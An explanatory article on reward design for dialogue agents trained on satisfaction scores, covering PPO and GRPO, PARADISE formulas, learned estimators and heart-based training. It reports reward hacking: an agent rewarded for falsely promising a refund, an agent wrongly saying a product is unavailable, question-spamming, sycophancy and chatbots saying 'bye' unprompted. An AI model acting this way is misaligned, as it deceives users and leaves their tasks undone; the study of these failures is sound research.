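# Reward design for simulated user satisfaction in dialogue systems

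## How a dialogue agent is trained on a satisfaction score

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, whether to rebook a flight, answer a question or keep someone company. Many developers now improve these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a number called a reward for the result, and shifts towards whatever earned a higher reward. A conversation has no reward as obvious as winning a game of chess, so developers who want an agent that leaves people satisfied must start with reward design, which here means deciding how to turn satisfaction into a number.

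### A conversation as a series of decisions

Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, put conversation into the standard terms of reinforcement learning. At each turn the agent faces a state: roughly, everything the two sides have said so far, plus whatever the agent has looked up. It takes an action, which here means a reply. The user answers, the state changes, and a reward may arrive. The rule that picks a reply given the state is the policy. In a current agent the policy is a language model, and training adjusts that model's internal weights. One complete conversation that the policy produces during training is a rollout, and the return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for a little less:

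return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first reply, and γ is the discount factor, a number above 0 and at most 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 after the third reply adds 8.1 to the return. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

A developer can give one final reward when the conversation ends, or a per-turn reward after each reply. The final reward is easier to define, but it doesn't distinguish good replies from bad ones. If the agent asks a useful question, makes a mistake and then repairs it, a final reward gives all three moves the same credit, as Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*. Working out which replies deserve credit or blame for how a conversation ended is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as interactions get longer, according to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement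 Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026).

Per-turn rewards ease that problem, but they need a believable number for every reply, and people rarely supply one. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label about 239,000 user turns from real conversations with ChatGPT. The model labelled 14% as complaints or corrections, barely 1% as praise, and 85% as neutral. Users may still be dissatisfied when their turns are labelled neutral, because someone who notices that an answer is incomplete will often just rephrase the request and carry on.

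### Simulated users

A simulated user is a program that plays the human side of the conversation. Older simulated users mostly followed rules. The program picked a goal at random, such as getting three tickets for a particular film tomorrow, and worked through a stack of things it still had to ask or state. Today the simulated user is usually a language model with a written persona and a goal.

Training needs a simulated user because it takes so many conversations. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent project that uses a simulated user's mood as the reward, used 500 scenarios with conversations of up to ten turns. At eight rollouts per scenario (an illustrative figure), one pass through a set that size takes 4,000 conversations, and training needs new ones as the policy changes. Recruited volunteers are slow and expensive at that scale, and real customers would have to put up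 with a half-trained agent's mistakes. With a simulated user, no person is bored or harmed, and another laboratory can rerun the experiment. *A Literature Review on Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) also cites low cost, reproducibility and minimal ethical risk, but concludes that simulated users still cannot directly replace real ones.

An agent can do much better with simulated users than with real people. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran one fixed agent on a benchmark of tool-using service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, and in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial language models played the user. Training makes those models helpful and explicit, and they remain so when they play a customer. An agent trained only with such simulated users gets little practice with people who are vague or impatient.

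### How rewards change the policy

Two algorithms do most of the work in this field. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It trains a second network, the value network, to predict the return from the current state. The difference between what happened and what the value network predicted is the advantage. If the prediction was 0.6 and the conversation earned 0.9, the advantage is about +0.3, and training makes the replies in that conversation more likely. PPO also limits the size of each step. It tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises

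min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where the clip function holds the ratio inside the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, the formula offers no gain for pushing it further. The limit matters a great deal. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman's group measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other restraint.

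Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, keeps the clipping and drops the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, argues that the value network requires extra memory and computation, since it is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the end. GRPO instead produces several rollouts from the same starting point and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

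In one example, four rollouts start from the same customer message. In each, a simulated user reports an emotion score, which rates its mood from 0 to 100, and the reward is the last score divided by 100. If the rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, their mean is 0.6. The squared differences from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3.

| Rollout | Last emotion score | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
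|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.00 |
| B | 70 | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.33 |
| C | 70 | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.33 |
| D | 10 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −1.67 |

Training now makes the agent's words in A more likely and those in D less likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage (*Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, 2026), so even a clumsy sentence in the middle of A gets +1.00.

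Only score differences within a group affect the advantages, so a simulated user who adds ten points to every score changes nothing. Small differences can produce large updates. If the four scores had been 70, 70, 70 and 72, the last rollout would have received an advantage of +1.73, more than A earned with its 90, even though the two extra points might be noise. If all four scores are identical, the formula gives zero divided by zero and the group provides no usable signal. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) works through this case. Because GRPO relies on comparisons within a group, developers often run it with many more samples per starting point than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The DeepSeekMath experiments used 64.

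### Four sources for the number

Neither algorithm determines where the reward comes from. A satisfaction reward can come from four main sources, and an invented exchange shows how they differ.

A customer writes to a shop that a kettle has arrived with a cracked lid, gives the order number and asks for a refund. The agent apologises for the damage and asks for the order number. The customer replies irritably that it was in the first message. The agent apologises again and promises that a £40 refund will arrive within five days. The customer says thank you and leaves, unaware that the payment system has rejected the refund.

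A hand-written formula combines things that a computer can count or look up. Gao and colleagues give an example that awards 20 points for a solved task and subtracts a small penalty for every turn. Suppose the shop's version subtracts one point per reply and gives nothing for a failure. Its only inputs are the payment record and the number of replies, so the customer's irritation and thanks do not affect the reward. There is no refund on record and the agent replied twice, so the reward is −2. If the refund had gone through, the reward would have been 18.

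Alternatively, the shop could collect old conversations that customers have rated and train a network to predict the ratings. This network is a satisfaction estimator, one kind of learned reward model (any trained network whose output serves as the reward). It takes a transcript as input and outputs a score, such as 3.9 on a scale of 1 to 5. The friendly ending probably raised the score and the repeated question probably lowered it, but nobody can tell the reason from the network's weights. This is a practical problem because reward models trained on people's preferences tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

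When the reward is based on simulated mood, the language model that plays the customer also produces the score. Given its persona, its goal and the conversation, it reports an emotion score after each reply, perhaps 25 after the needless question and 80 after the promise. Under the RLVER scheme, the final reward would be 0.80. Other projects use other scales. The simulated users that Naous and colleagues trained write a private thought and a rating from 1 to 5 before each message, while *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) reduces the simulated user's emotion to +1, 0 or −1. *EIBench* (2026) turns the changes from one reply to the next into per-turn rewards. In the kettle case, the simulated customer cannot see the payment record, so the failed refund does not affect its emotion score.

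The remaining source is a set of written criteria. The developer writes a rubric, which lists the criteria and their weights, and a judge model (a language model instructed to score a reply or a conversation) marks each criterion as met or not met. In Gunjal and colleagues' version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. The shop's rubric might give a weight of 1 to acknowledging the damage, 1 to not asking for information the customer has already given, and 2 to stating the amount and timing of the refund. The judge model reads the transcript and the rubric and marks yes, no, yes, so the reward is (1 + 0 + 2) / 4, or 0.75. If the shop adds a criterion with a weight of 4 that the payment record confirms the refund, and gives the judge model that record, the new criterion is not met and the reward for the same conversation drops to 3/8,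 or about 0.38.

### What the number stands for

The kettle exchange also separates four things that are often grouped together as "satisfaction". Satisfaction proper is the customer's own judgement of the service, which was fairly high at the end of the chat. Emotional state is how the customer feels, which depends on much besides the agent. Someone having a bad week can be gloomy and still think the shop did well. Task success is whether the task was completed, whatever the customer thinks, and here it was not. The fourth is the customer's longer-term interest. If that kettle model is under a safety recall, the customer needed to be told, even though the recall would not come up in answering a question about refunds.

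The sign of the reward can depend on which of these a developer has in mind. Gao and colleagues list the number of turns per conversation as something to minimise in a system that books tickets but maximise in a social chatbot, where it is used as a measure of engagement. The number of turns doesn't show whether the user was better off for the conversation in either case.

### Why satisfaction invites reward hacking

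Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe it as a gap between the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, and the proxy that training optimises. The two tend to rise together early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs for which the proxy measures quality poorly, and the score keeps rising while quality falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In language models, this typically leads to padding and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user.

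Reward hacking is somewhat harder in mathematics and programming, because a developer can often use a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the model's output against a known correct answer or state. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. A model can still hack this reward by guessing the correct answer and inventing the working.

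The payment record shows whether the shop sent £40, but no record holds the correct value for how pleased the customer ought to be, so every satisfaction score is an estimate. Suppose a GRPO group contains the kettle conversation, where the agent's false promise left the simulated customer's satisfaction at 80. In another rollout in the group, the agent admits that the payment system rejected the refund and promises that a colleague will call. The customer is less happy with that and ends on 45, so training makes false promises more likely. The hand-written formula would give both conversations −2, because both failed after two replies, so training on it would favour neither the lie nor the honest reply.

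Spelling out the criteria does not remove the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with detailed rubrics and a weak judge model. The weak judge's reward rose sharply, but the score from a panel of three stronger models, applying the same rubrics to the same answers, improved much less and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues at Tencent call emotion scores "verifiable" because each score follows from explicit reasoning about the simulated user's persona, history and goals. A reader can trace such a score to its stated reasons, but there is no correct score to compare it with.

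Developers face the same difficulty when they test the finished agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated training environments, warns that most projects check their simulated users against other language models, so a reported gain may show only that the agent has adapted to the evaluator.

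## Satisfaction as a hand-written formula

The oldest way to score a conversation is to count things in it and add them up. Anyone with the transcript, the task record and the formula can recompute the score. The hard part is choosing what to count and how to weight each item.

### PARADISE

In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed letting users' ratings set the weights. They worked at AT&T on telephone agents, such as one that gives out train times, and they assumed that a caller's satisfaction depends on whether the task succeeded and on what the call cost the caller in time, turns or corrections. Their formula is

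performance = α × N(κ) − [w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …]

Here κ (kappa) measures task success, each c is a cost, and α and the w's are weights.

To calculate κ, a developer compares the details exchanged in the calls with an answer key. For a train enquiry the key holds the two cities, the part of the day and the departure time. If P(A) is the share of details that match the key and P(E) is the share that would match by luck, then

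κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match. In one of the paper's examples, 79.5% of details match and 7.9% would match by luck, which gives a κ of 0.777.

The function N converts each quantity to a z-score by subtracting the average over all calls and dividing by the standard deviation. This puts seconds, utterances and κ on one scale, so their weights can be compared. To set the weights, the developer asks callers to rate their calls, then uses linear regression to find the weights that best predict the ratings.

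Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers, who rated their calls from 1 to 6. The regression left two terms:

performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

Repairs are utterances spent correcting a misunderstanding. The total number of utterances dropped out of the formula because most long calls had many repairs. In this data, κ averages 0.747 (standard deviation 0.348) and repairs average 18.5 (standard deviation 12.3). Four of the callers then score as follows.

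| Caller | κ | Repairs | N(κ) | N(repairs) | Performance | Caller's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | −1.46 | +1.43 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 0.73 | −0.69 | +0.83 | 4 |
| C | 0.46 | 18 | −0.82 | −0.04 | −0.30 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 30 | 0.73 | +0.93 | −0.44 | 1 |

Callers A and B both got the right train. B's agent confirmed each detail separately and kept confusing Torino with Trento. A's agent included its confirmation in the next question, and A corrected it while answering that question, so the correction counts as half a repair. Caller C left with some details wrong but still scores higher than D, who got everything right after 30 repairs. This ranking follows the ratings, but a railway that mainly wants people to catch the right train might prefer a different ranking.

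Once the developer has the weights, the formula can score new calls without user ratings, so it can be used as a reward. The paper cautions that its measure of success gives no extra credit for a better solution, such as an express train instead of a local one, and that a formula fitted to one agent may not suit another. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes later tests that fitted the weights on one telephone system and applied them to another. Predictions were much better for a train timetable system than for a voice-dialling system, and the method could not distinguish between different groups of users.

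### From fitted weights to a reward

Walker (2011), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, used a PARADISE formula to train ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. ELVIS started by choosing at random among several ways of leading the call, summarising a folder and reading out messages. Seventy-three people completed three calls each, which gave 219 conversations, and filled in a survey after every call. The survey produced a satisfaction score with a maximum of 40. The regression gave

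performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

with every quantity normalised. Recognition is how well the system understood the caller's speech, interruptions are how often the caller talked over it, and rejections are how often it replied that it had not understood.

This formula explained only 39% of the variation in satisfaction, and about as much in conversations held back from the fit. Two of its terms would also make odd rewards. Completion records whether the caller believed the task was done, which Walker chose because it had predicted satisfaction better than a check of the answers. The kettle customer from the previous section, who wrongly believes that a refund is coming, would therefore count as a success. Rejections have a positive weight, perhaps because people prefer an admission of confusion to a wrong guess, but an agent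 free to choose its words could earn that reward by pretending not to understand. ELVIS couldn't do this because its designers had fixed what it said when recognition failed.

Each conversation's performance score became its final reward, and every earlier step received zero. The Q-learning algorithm then estimated how much final reward each choice would lead to and picked the best option in each situation. The resulting policy was to tell callers what they could say at each point and to read out the first matching message straight away.

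Walker tested this policy on six new people in 18 conversations. Average satisfaction rose from 27.5 to 31.7, and reported completion rose from 85% to 94%. Calls also grew longer, from 23.1 system turns to 29.2. Under a rule that gives 20 points for completion and subtracts one per turn, the average reward would have fallen from −6.1 to −10.4, so the old behaviour would have scored higher even though people liked it less. Six people are too few to estimate the size of the gain precisely (p = 0.047), but the example shows that callers may accept a longer call if it goes smoothly.

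### A bonus for success and a charge per turn

Developers of task-oriented agents have nonetheless mostly used some version of the simpler rule. It needs no survey, and its average value is easy to write down:

average reward = bonus × chance of success − charge × average number of turns

The agent's behavior depends on the ratio of charge to bonus. With a bonus of 20 and a charge of 1, an extra question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 1/20, or five percentage points. If confirming the card number first would keep 3% of refunds from failing, training would still teach the shop's agent to skip the confirmation. A developer who considers a failed refund worse than this ratio implies must raise the bonus by hand, whereas PARADISE would estimate the ratio from ratings.

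The per-turn penalty also gives the agent an incentive to abandon difficult customers. Suppose success earns 20 points, each turn loses one point, and a case needs ten more turns with a 40% chance of ending well. Continuing has an expected reward of 0.4 × 20 − 10 = −2 points, while ending the conversation now gives 0. The usual remedy is a separate penalty for failure, which the designer must also set by hand.

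The formula has no term for a rude reply or for whether the customer understood what would happen next. It also penalizes the agent for turns the customer caused, for instance by changing the order halfway through.

### Paying for changes in satisfaction

*Interacting with Non-Cooperative User* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a satisfaction term to the usual bonus. Its agent chats about films and tries to steer the conversation from a starting topic, such as the actor Andy Lau, to a goal topic, such as the film *Raging Fire*. It moves one step at a time through a map of related topics. The simulated user raises other topics when unhappy with those so far, and leaves when very unhappy. The reward after each turn is the sum of five terms.

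| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Change in satisfaction | 100 × (satisfaction now − satisfaction one turn earlier) |
| Quitting | −10 if the user leaves |
| Progress | change in distance to the goal, multiplied by e^(−0.02t) on turn t |
| Success | +20 on reaching the goal topic |
| Failure | −10 if the agent has not reached it within 20 turns |

As printed, the progress term subtracts the old distance from the new one, which would reward the agent for moving away from the goal. This is presumably a misprint, so the example below reverses the sign.

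Each simulated user has a hidden preference for every topic, and satisfaction is calculated as the average preference for the topics discussed so far. Suppose that average is 0.60 and the agent brings up a topic that the user likes at only 0.30 but that is one step closer to the goal. On turn 2, the average falls to 0.45, so the agent loses 15 points and gains about 1 for the step. A user of average tolerance also starts changing the subject, because satisfaction has dropped below 0.5. On turn 10, the same topic lowers the average by only 0.03, and the agent loses 3 points. The agent therefore loses much more by displeasing the user early, and the trained agent did favour the user's tastes at the start and the goal later.

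Lei and colleagues' agent compromised between reaching the goal and satisfying the user. It scored 29.7 for reaching the goal (a percentage that shrinks as conversations get longer) and 59.3 for satisfaction. An agent that always chose the topic nearest the goal scored 57.0 and 53.5, and one that always chose the user's favourite topic scored 1.2 and 62.1. Every user was simulated, and the satisfaction score is the same average that the agent was rewarded for, so the figures don't show whether people would enjoy the conversations. More recent projects base the reward on changes in the mood that a language model outputs while simulating the user.

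### Signs in the user's own words

Real people reveal some of their reactions in what they type. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) proposed computing rewards from signs of these reactions, arguing that asking people to press a button for each good reply does not scale. The signs included positive sentiment, a shift from negative to positive sentiment, longer conversations and more words typed by the user.

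A follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), checked such signs against people's explicit opinions. The team put a varied set of chatbots online, collected about 46,000 pairs of user message and reply, and let users vote replies up or down. They then computed 30 candidate rewards and compared their values for replies with positive, neutral and negative votes. Only some were higher for the replies people liked, and the team kept eight. Some of these depend on the agent's own words, such as whether it asks questions or repeats itself. Others depend on the user's laughter or sentiment, or on how closely the two sides' words match. Conversation length and the specificity of replies failed this check, even though earlier research had treated long conversations as a sign of engagement.

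The team then trained separate chatbots on the stored conversations, each with a single kind of reward. Crowdworkers talked to the chatbots and scored each one on seven-point scales for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy.

| What the reward measured | Quality (out of 7) | Total (out of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Less repetition by the agent | 2.48 | 15.48 |
| Words shared with the user's message | 2.58 | 14.60 |
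| Users' up and down votes | 2.53 | 14.53 |
| Positive sentiment from the user | 2.60 | 14.40 |
| Laughter from the user | 2.53 | 14.28 |
| Questions asked by the agent | 2.43 | 14.05 |
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | 2.05 | 12.85 |
| Positive sentiment from the agent | 1.90 | 12.05 |

Jaques and colleagues stress that rewarding positive sentiment from the user gave the highest quality rating, and that avoiding repetition gave the highest total. The margins of error are about half a point on quality and two points on the total, so the first six rows are practically tied. The clearer result is that the chatbot rewarded for sounding cheerful did worst. Votes worked no better as a reward than the computed signs, which the team attributed to users voting too rarely.

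All eight totals are below the 16.03 scored by the original chatbot, which had no reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison of training algorithms, the two best chatbots earned higher rewards than the original, drawing more positive reactions from users, but their total ratings were lower, at 12.18 and 11.30. Jaques and colleagues suspected that training on a small, fixed set of conversations had made the chatbots repetitive, so the rewards may be only partly to blame for the lower ratings. They also conceded that their rewards probably don't cover everything that makes a conversation good.

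One of their examples shows how easily an agent can exploit a sign of this kind. A chatbot that maximised the reward for asking questions, with no other restraint, produced only questions and made every sentence as long as the system allowed. To prevent this, the team penalised the chatbot for straying from the original language model's word choices. This kept its language plausible but changed only the training method, not the flawed reward.

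### A hidden goal and a program that checks it

Hand-written formulas work better for shopping than for small talk because a program can check what is in the cart. *Ecom-RLVE* (2026), an open-source project that began at a hackathon, is a set of eight training environments for shopping agents, covering tasks such as filling a cart, arranging a return and answering questions about store policy. Each environment generates a hidden goal, such as three products in particular sizes and quantities. A language model plays the customer and often leaves out a requirement so that the agent has to ask. A program computes the score, without input from the language model, by comparing the outcome with the hidden goal.

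The reward has three parts:

- a task reward for achieving the goal
- an efficiency reward, which counts only the turns that the agent's mistakes caused
- a penalty for recommending products that the agent never looked up

The efficiency rule removes one unfairness of the plain charge per turn, since a customer's follow-up question costs the agent nothing.

The task reward for carts uses the F1 score, which combines the share of the cart that is correct with the share of the order that is in the cart. The project's developers describe two episodes. In the easy one, the customer wanted a single product, and the agent finished in three turns with +1.00 for the task, +0.33 for efficiency and a total of +0.80. In the hard one, the customer wanted a 100-watt charger, an air fryer with a charcoal filter and three tank tops in size XS. The agent added the right charger, a fryer with a bamboo filter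 and three tops in XL. After the customer complained several times, the agent added two XS tops, left the XL ones in the cart and said that the charcoal filter didn't exist, although it had seen it in the catalogue. The customer gave up on the fryer.

That cart held seven items, including three of the five ordered, so its item-level F1 was 0.5. The recorded task reward was about 0, so the scale apparently maps an F1 of 0.5 to zero. Efficiency was −0.43 and the total was −0.06. Weights of 0.75 for the task and 0.15 for efficiency would reproduce both totals.

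The customer's irritation affected this reward only through the wasted turns. The total would have been the same if the agent had apologised gracefully each time or been insulting. The penalty covers only recommendations of products the agent never looked up, so it does not apply when the agent falsely says that the catalogue lacks a product.

In a first experiment, the developers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 300 steps on cart building alone. It progressed to harder carts as training went on, so a model can learn that skill from the reward. The experiment didn't test whether customers would be happier with the result.

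### What code can check

*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) sets out what a program can check about a shopping conversation and which records it needs. The program needs only the final cart to check whether the customer got the right products. With the catalogue and a log of the environment's state, it can also check the agent's claims about products and determine why the conversation ended. Checking those claims would have caught the false statement about the charcoal filter. For frustration, the program can only report the level that the simulated user recorded for itself.

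A formula can measure task success well where a reliable record exists, like the payment record in the kettle case, and it can measure effort reasonably well. Feelings such as irritation are harder to measure because the developer has to detect them in language, which usually takes a trained model. The website that Jaques and colleagues built used a neural network called DeepMoji to detect sentiment, and interaction-quality estimators are trained on people's ratings to score each exchange. Anyone can still recompute the sum, but one of its inputs now comes from a network whose workings nobody can read. A formula also omits whatever its author did not think of, such as the safety recall on the kettle.

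Fitting the weights to people's ratings doesn't guarantee that the formula will give weight to task success. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, repeated the PARADISE procedure with programmers who used a coding assistant to judge whether a medical records system met legal privacy and security requirements. The programmers gave the assistant's answers average ratings of about 3.3 out of 4. Against experts' answers, the assistant's F1 score was 0.38 for whether a requirement was met and 0.20 for locating the relevant code. In one case the assistant cited the code for resetting a password as evidence about creating one, and the programmer strongly agreed.

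The regression started with 21 possible predictors and kept three:

satisfaction = −0.583 × N(words per response) − 0.485 × N(turns that supplied data) + 0.422 × N(proactive turns)

Task success dropped out of the formula. The second term is close to a fixed penalty per turn, because the number of turns that supplied data correlated at 0.98 with the total number of turns. With 21 candidate predictors and 32 conversations, another sample might well select different predictors, so the exact weights are not very reliable. The gap between ratings and accuracy is much harder to attribute to chance. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn developers not to train an agent on their formula, because doing so would make its wrong answers more convincing without making it more accurate.

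## Scorers trained on people's ratings and reactions

Designers who write a reward formula by hand have to say in advance what makes a conversation good, whereas a satisfaction estimator learns this from conversations people have rated. The quality of the estimator's reward therefore depends on who gave the ratings and why.

### Interaction quality

Early estimators mostly relied on experts' scores. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) used recordings of Let's Go, a telephone service for bus times in Pittsburgh. Three experts scored all 4,885 turns in 200 calls for interaction quality, from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied). Each score covered the call up to that point, and the median of the three became the label. Expert scores vary less than callers' own ratings, but they are an outsider's judgement of how the call was going.

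The estimator doesn't receive the caller's words or goal. After each exchange, its inputs are whether the speech recogniser understood the caller, how confident the recogniser was, what type of thing the system said, and whether the system was confirming something or repeating its last question. Its estimate then replaces the success bonus in the usual reward of 20 points for success minus one per turn:

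quality-based reward = 5 × (final quality score − 1) − number of turns

The usual, success-based reward gives a successful ten-turn call 10 points, however annoying the call was. The quality-based reward gives the same call 10 points if its final quality score is 5, and −5 if the score is 2.

Ultes's estimator was a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in both directions. In a first test, versions of it reached an average recall of up to 0.78 (the share of cases recognised at each of the five scores, averaged over the scores), compared with 0.69 for human raters. These results were inflated because parts of the same call appeared in both the training and test data, so the network could memorise them. When Ultes kept each call entirely in one set, the best version reached 0.54, compared with 0.44 for the older estimator, and its estimates were within one point of the label 94% of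 the time.

Ultes then used the estimator to train agents that find restaurants, hotels and laptops. Each cell below shows averages over five such tasks, first for the success-based reward and then for the quality-based one.

| Simulated speech errors | Task success | Estimated quality | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% → 98% | 3.31 → 3.48 | 5.8 → 5.5 |
| 15% | 92% → 91% | 3.02 → 3.20 | 7.1 → 6.5 |
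| 30% | 83% → 82% | 2.78 → 2.97 | 8.2 → 7.7 |

The agents completed about as many tasks without a reward for task success as with one. The evidence for the quality gains is weaker, because the same estimator supplied the reward and measured quality, and all the callers were simulated.

Many commercial speech services return only a transcript, so *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (Rojas-Barahona, 2021) introduced an estimator that scores satisfaction from the words. On a bus task with six constraints, the agent trained on its scores succeeded in 97% of simulated calls, compared with 81% for the success-based reward, and needed 8.9 turns instead of 11. But in a preliminary test on restaurant bookings, the agent trained with the same estimator succeeded only 44% of the time, compared with 99% for the success-based reward. Words learned from bus enquiries may mean little in a restaurant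 search, unlike signals such as a repeated question, which mean much the same in any telephone service.

### Asking users, or watching when they leave

In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) had the system ask callers for feedback only when it could not confidently predict their answer. After each call to a restaurant information line, a neural network compressed the record of the call into 64 numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, compared those numbers with the ones from earlier calls and estimated the probability that the caller would report success. If the probability was between 15% and 85%, the system asked whether the caller had found all the information they wanted. Otherwise it used its own prediction. The caller's answer or the prediction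 then determined the success bonus in the usual reward.

The system asked callers for feedback 454 times over three training runs of 850 calls each, or about 151 times per run. In the later part of training, callers reported success in 90.9% of calls, compared with 87.1% for a system that asked every time and treated every answer as correct. The Gaussian process allows for callers sometimes answering carelessly, but when it made mistakes, it mostly mistook failures for successes. Among calls where the system did not ask, it recognised nearly all of those that callers considered successes but only 52% of those they considered failures.

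Open-ended conversation is harder to score. In the 2017 Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for conversational agents, one team collected 4,340 conversations that users had rated from 1 to 5. The team fitted a linear regression to predict the ratings from 23 features, including the length of the reply, the user's sentiment and signs of confusion. The predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with users' scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. Speech recognition errors and the user's mood probably also affected the scores, and the data excluded users who left without rating.

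People who never give a rating still decide when to leave. *DEUS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a user starts with a limited amount of patience, loses some on every turn and leaves when it runs out. It estimates the starting amount and the loss per turn so that users who gave up ran out on their last turn and users who succeeded had some patience left. In simulation, an agent trained for one type of user succeeded with only 11.1% of users of another type, who disliked long lists of questions. Retraining on the inferred losses raised this to 40.5%. This test favoured the method, because the simulated users really did have limited patience that ran down in this way. In real conversations with crowdworkers, estimated remaining patience rose with their ratings, but some successful conversations ended with none left.

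### Training on hearts

Chat apps give developers far more feedback than surveys do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses reactions to Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot. Users can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction, and about one message in a thousand gets one.

The team preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether people came back. When the share of a new user's messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return.

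The scorer, P[Love], is a Llama 3 language model with 8 billion parameters and a classifier in place of its usual output layer. It reads up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message and the chatbot's response, then estimates the probability of a heart. Han and colleagues trained it on a million examples and set the share with hearts at 10%, because a rate of one in a thousand would have given the model little to learn from. P[Love] scores a response that received a heart higher than one that didn't about 85% of the time.

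P[Love] also predicted how users would react to whole chatbots. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. None of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the test could not show how accurate P[Love] would be for a chatbot trained to raise its P[Love] score.

The team combined P[Love] with two scorers based on expert annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each scorer had its own set of prompts. The chatbot produced four responses to a prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for P[Love]. The team then randomly assigned real users to the three resulting chatbots, each of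 which answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. That gain is statistically clear, but the 9.7% gain is less certain. Han and colleagues report a 95% interval of about 1% to 19% for it, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because their calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

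According to the paper's summary, training raised hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The table doesn't really support the helpfulness claim for the aggressive chatbot, whose helpfulness score fell by 16%. The scale is arbitrary, but the drop is almost four times the moderate chatbot's.

### The "bye" hack

The chatbots trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also began to end conversations for no reason. In one example, a user says hello and the chatbot replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times and the aggressive chatbot says goodbye after every message. Both chatbots trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

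The cause was in the training data. People often give a heart as a parting gesture, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. P[Love] correctly learned that farewells attract hearts, but its scores didn't reflect that the hearts were for the conversation before the farewell. This is the credit assignment problem again, this time in the scorer's training data, before reinforcement learning begins.

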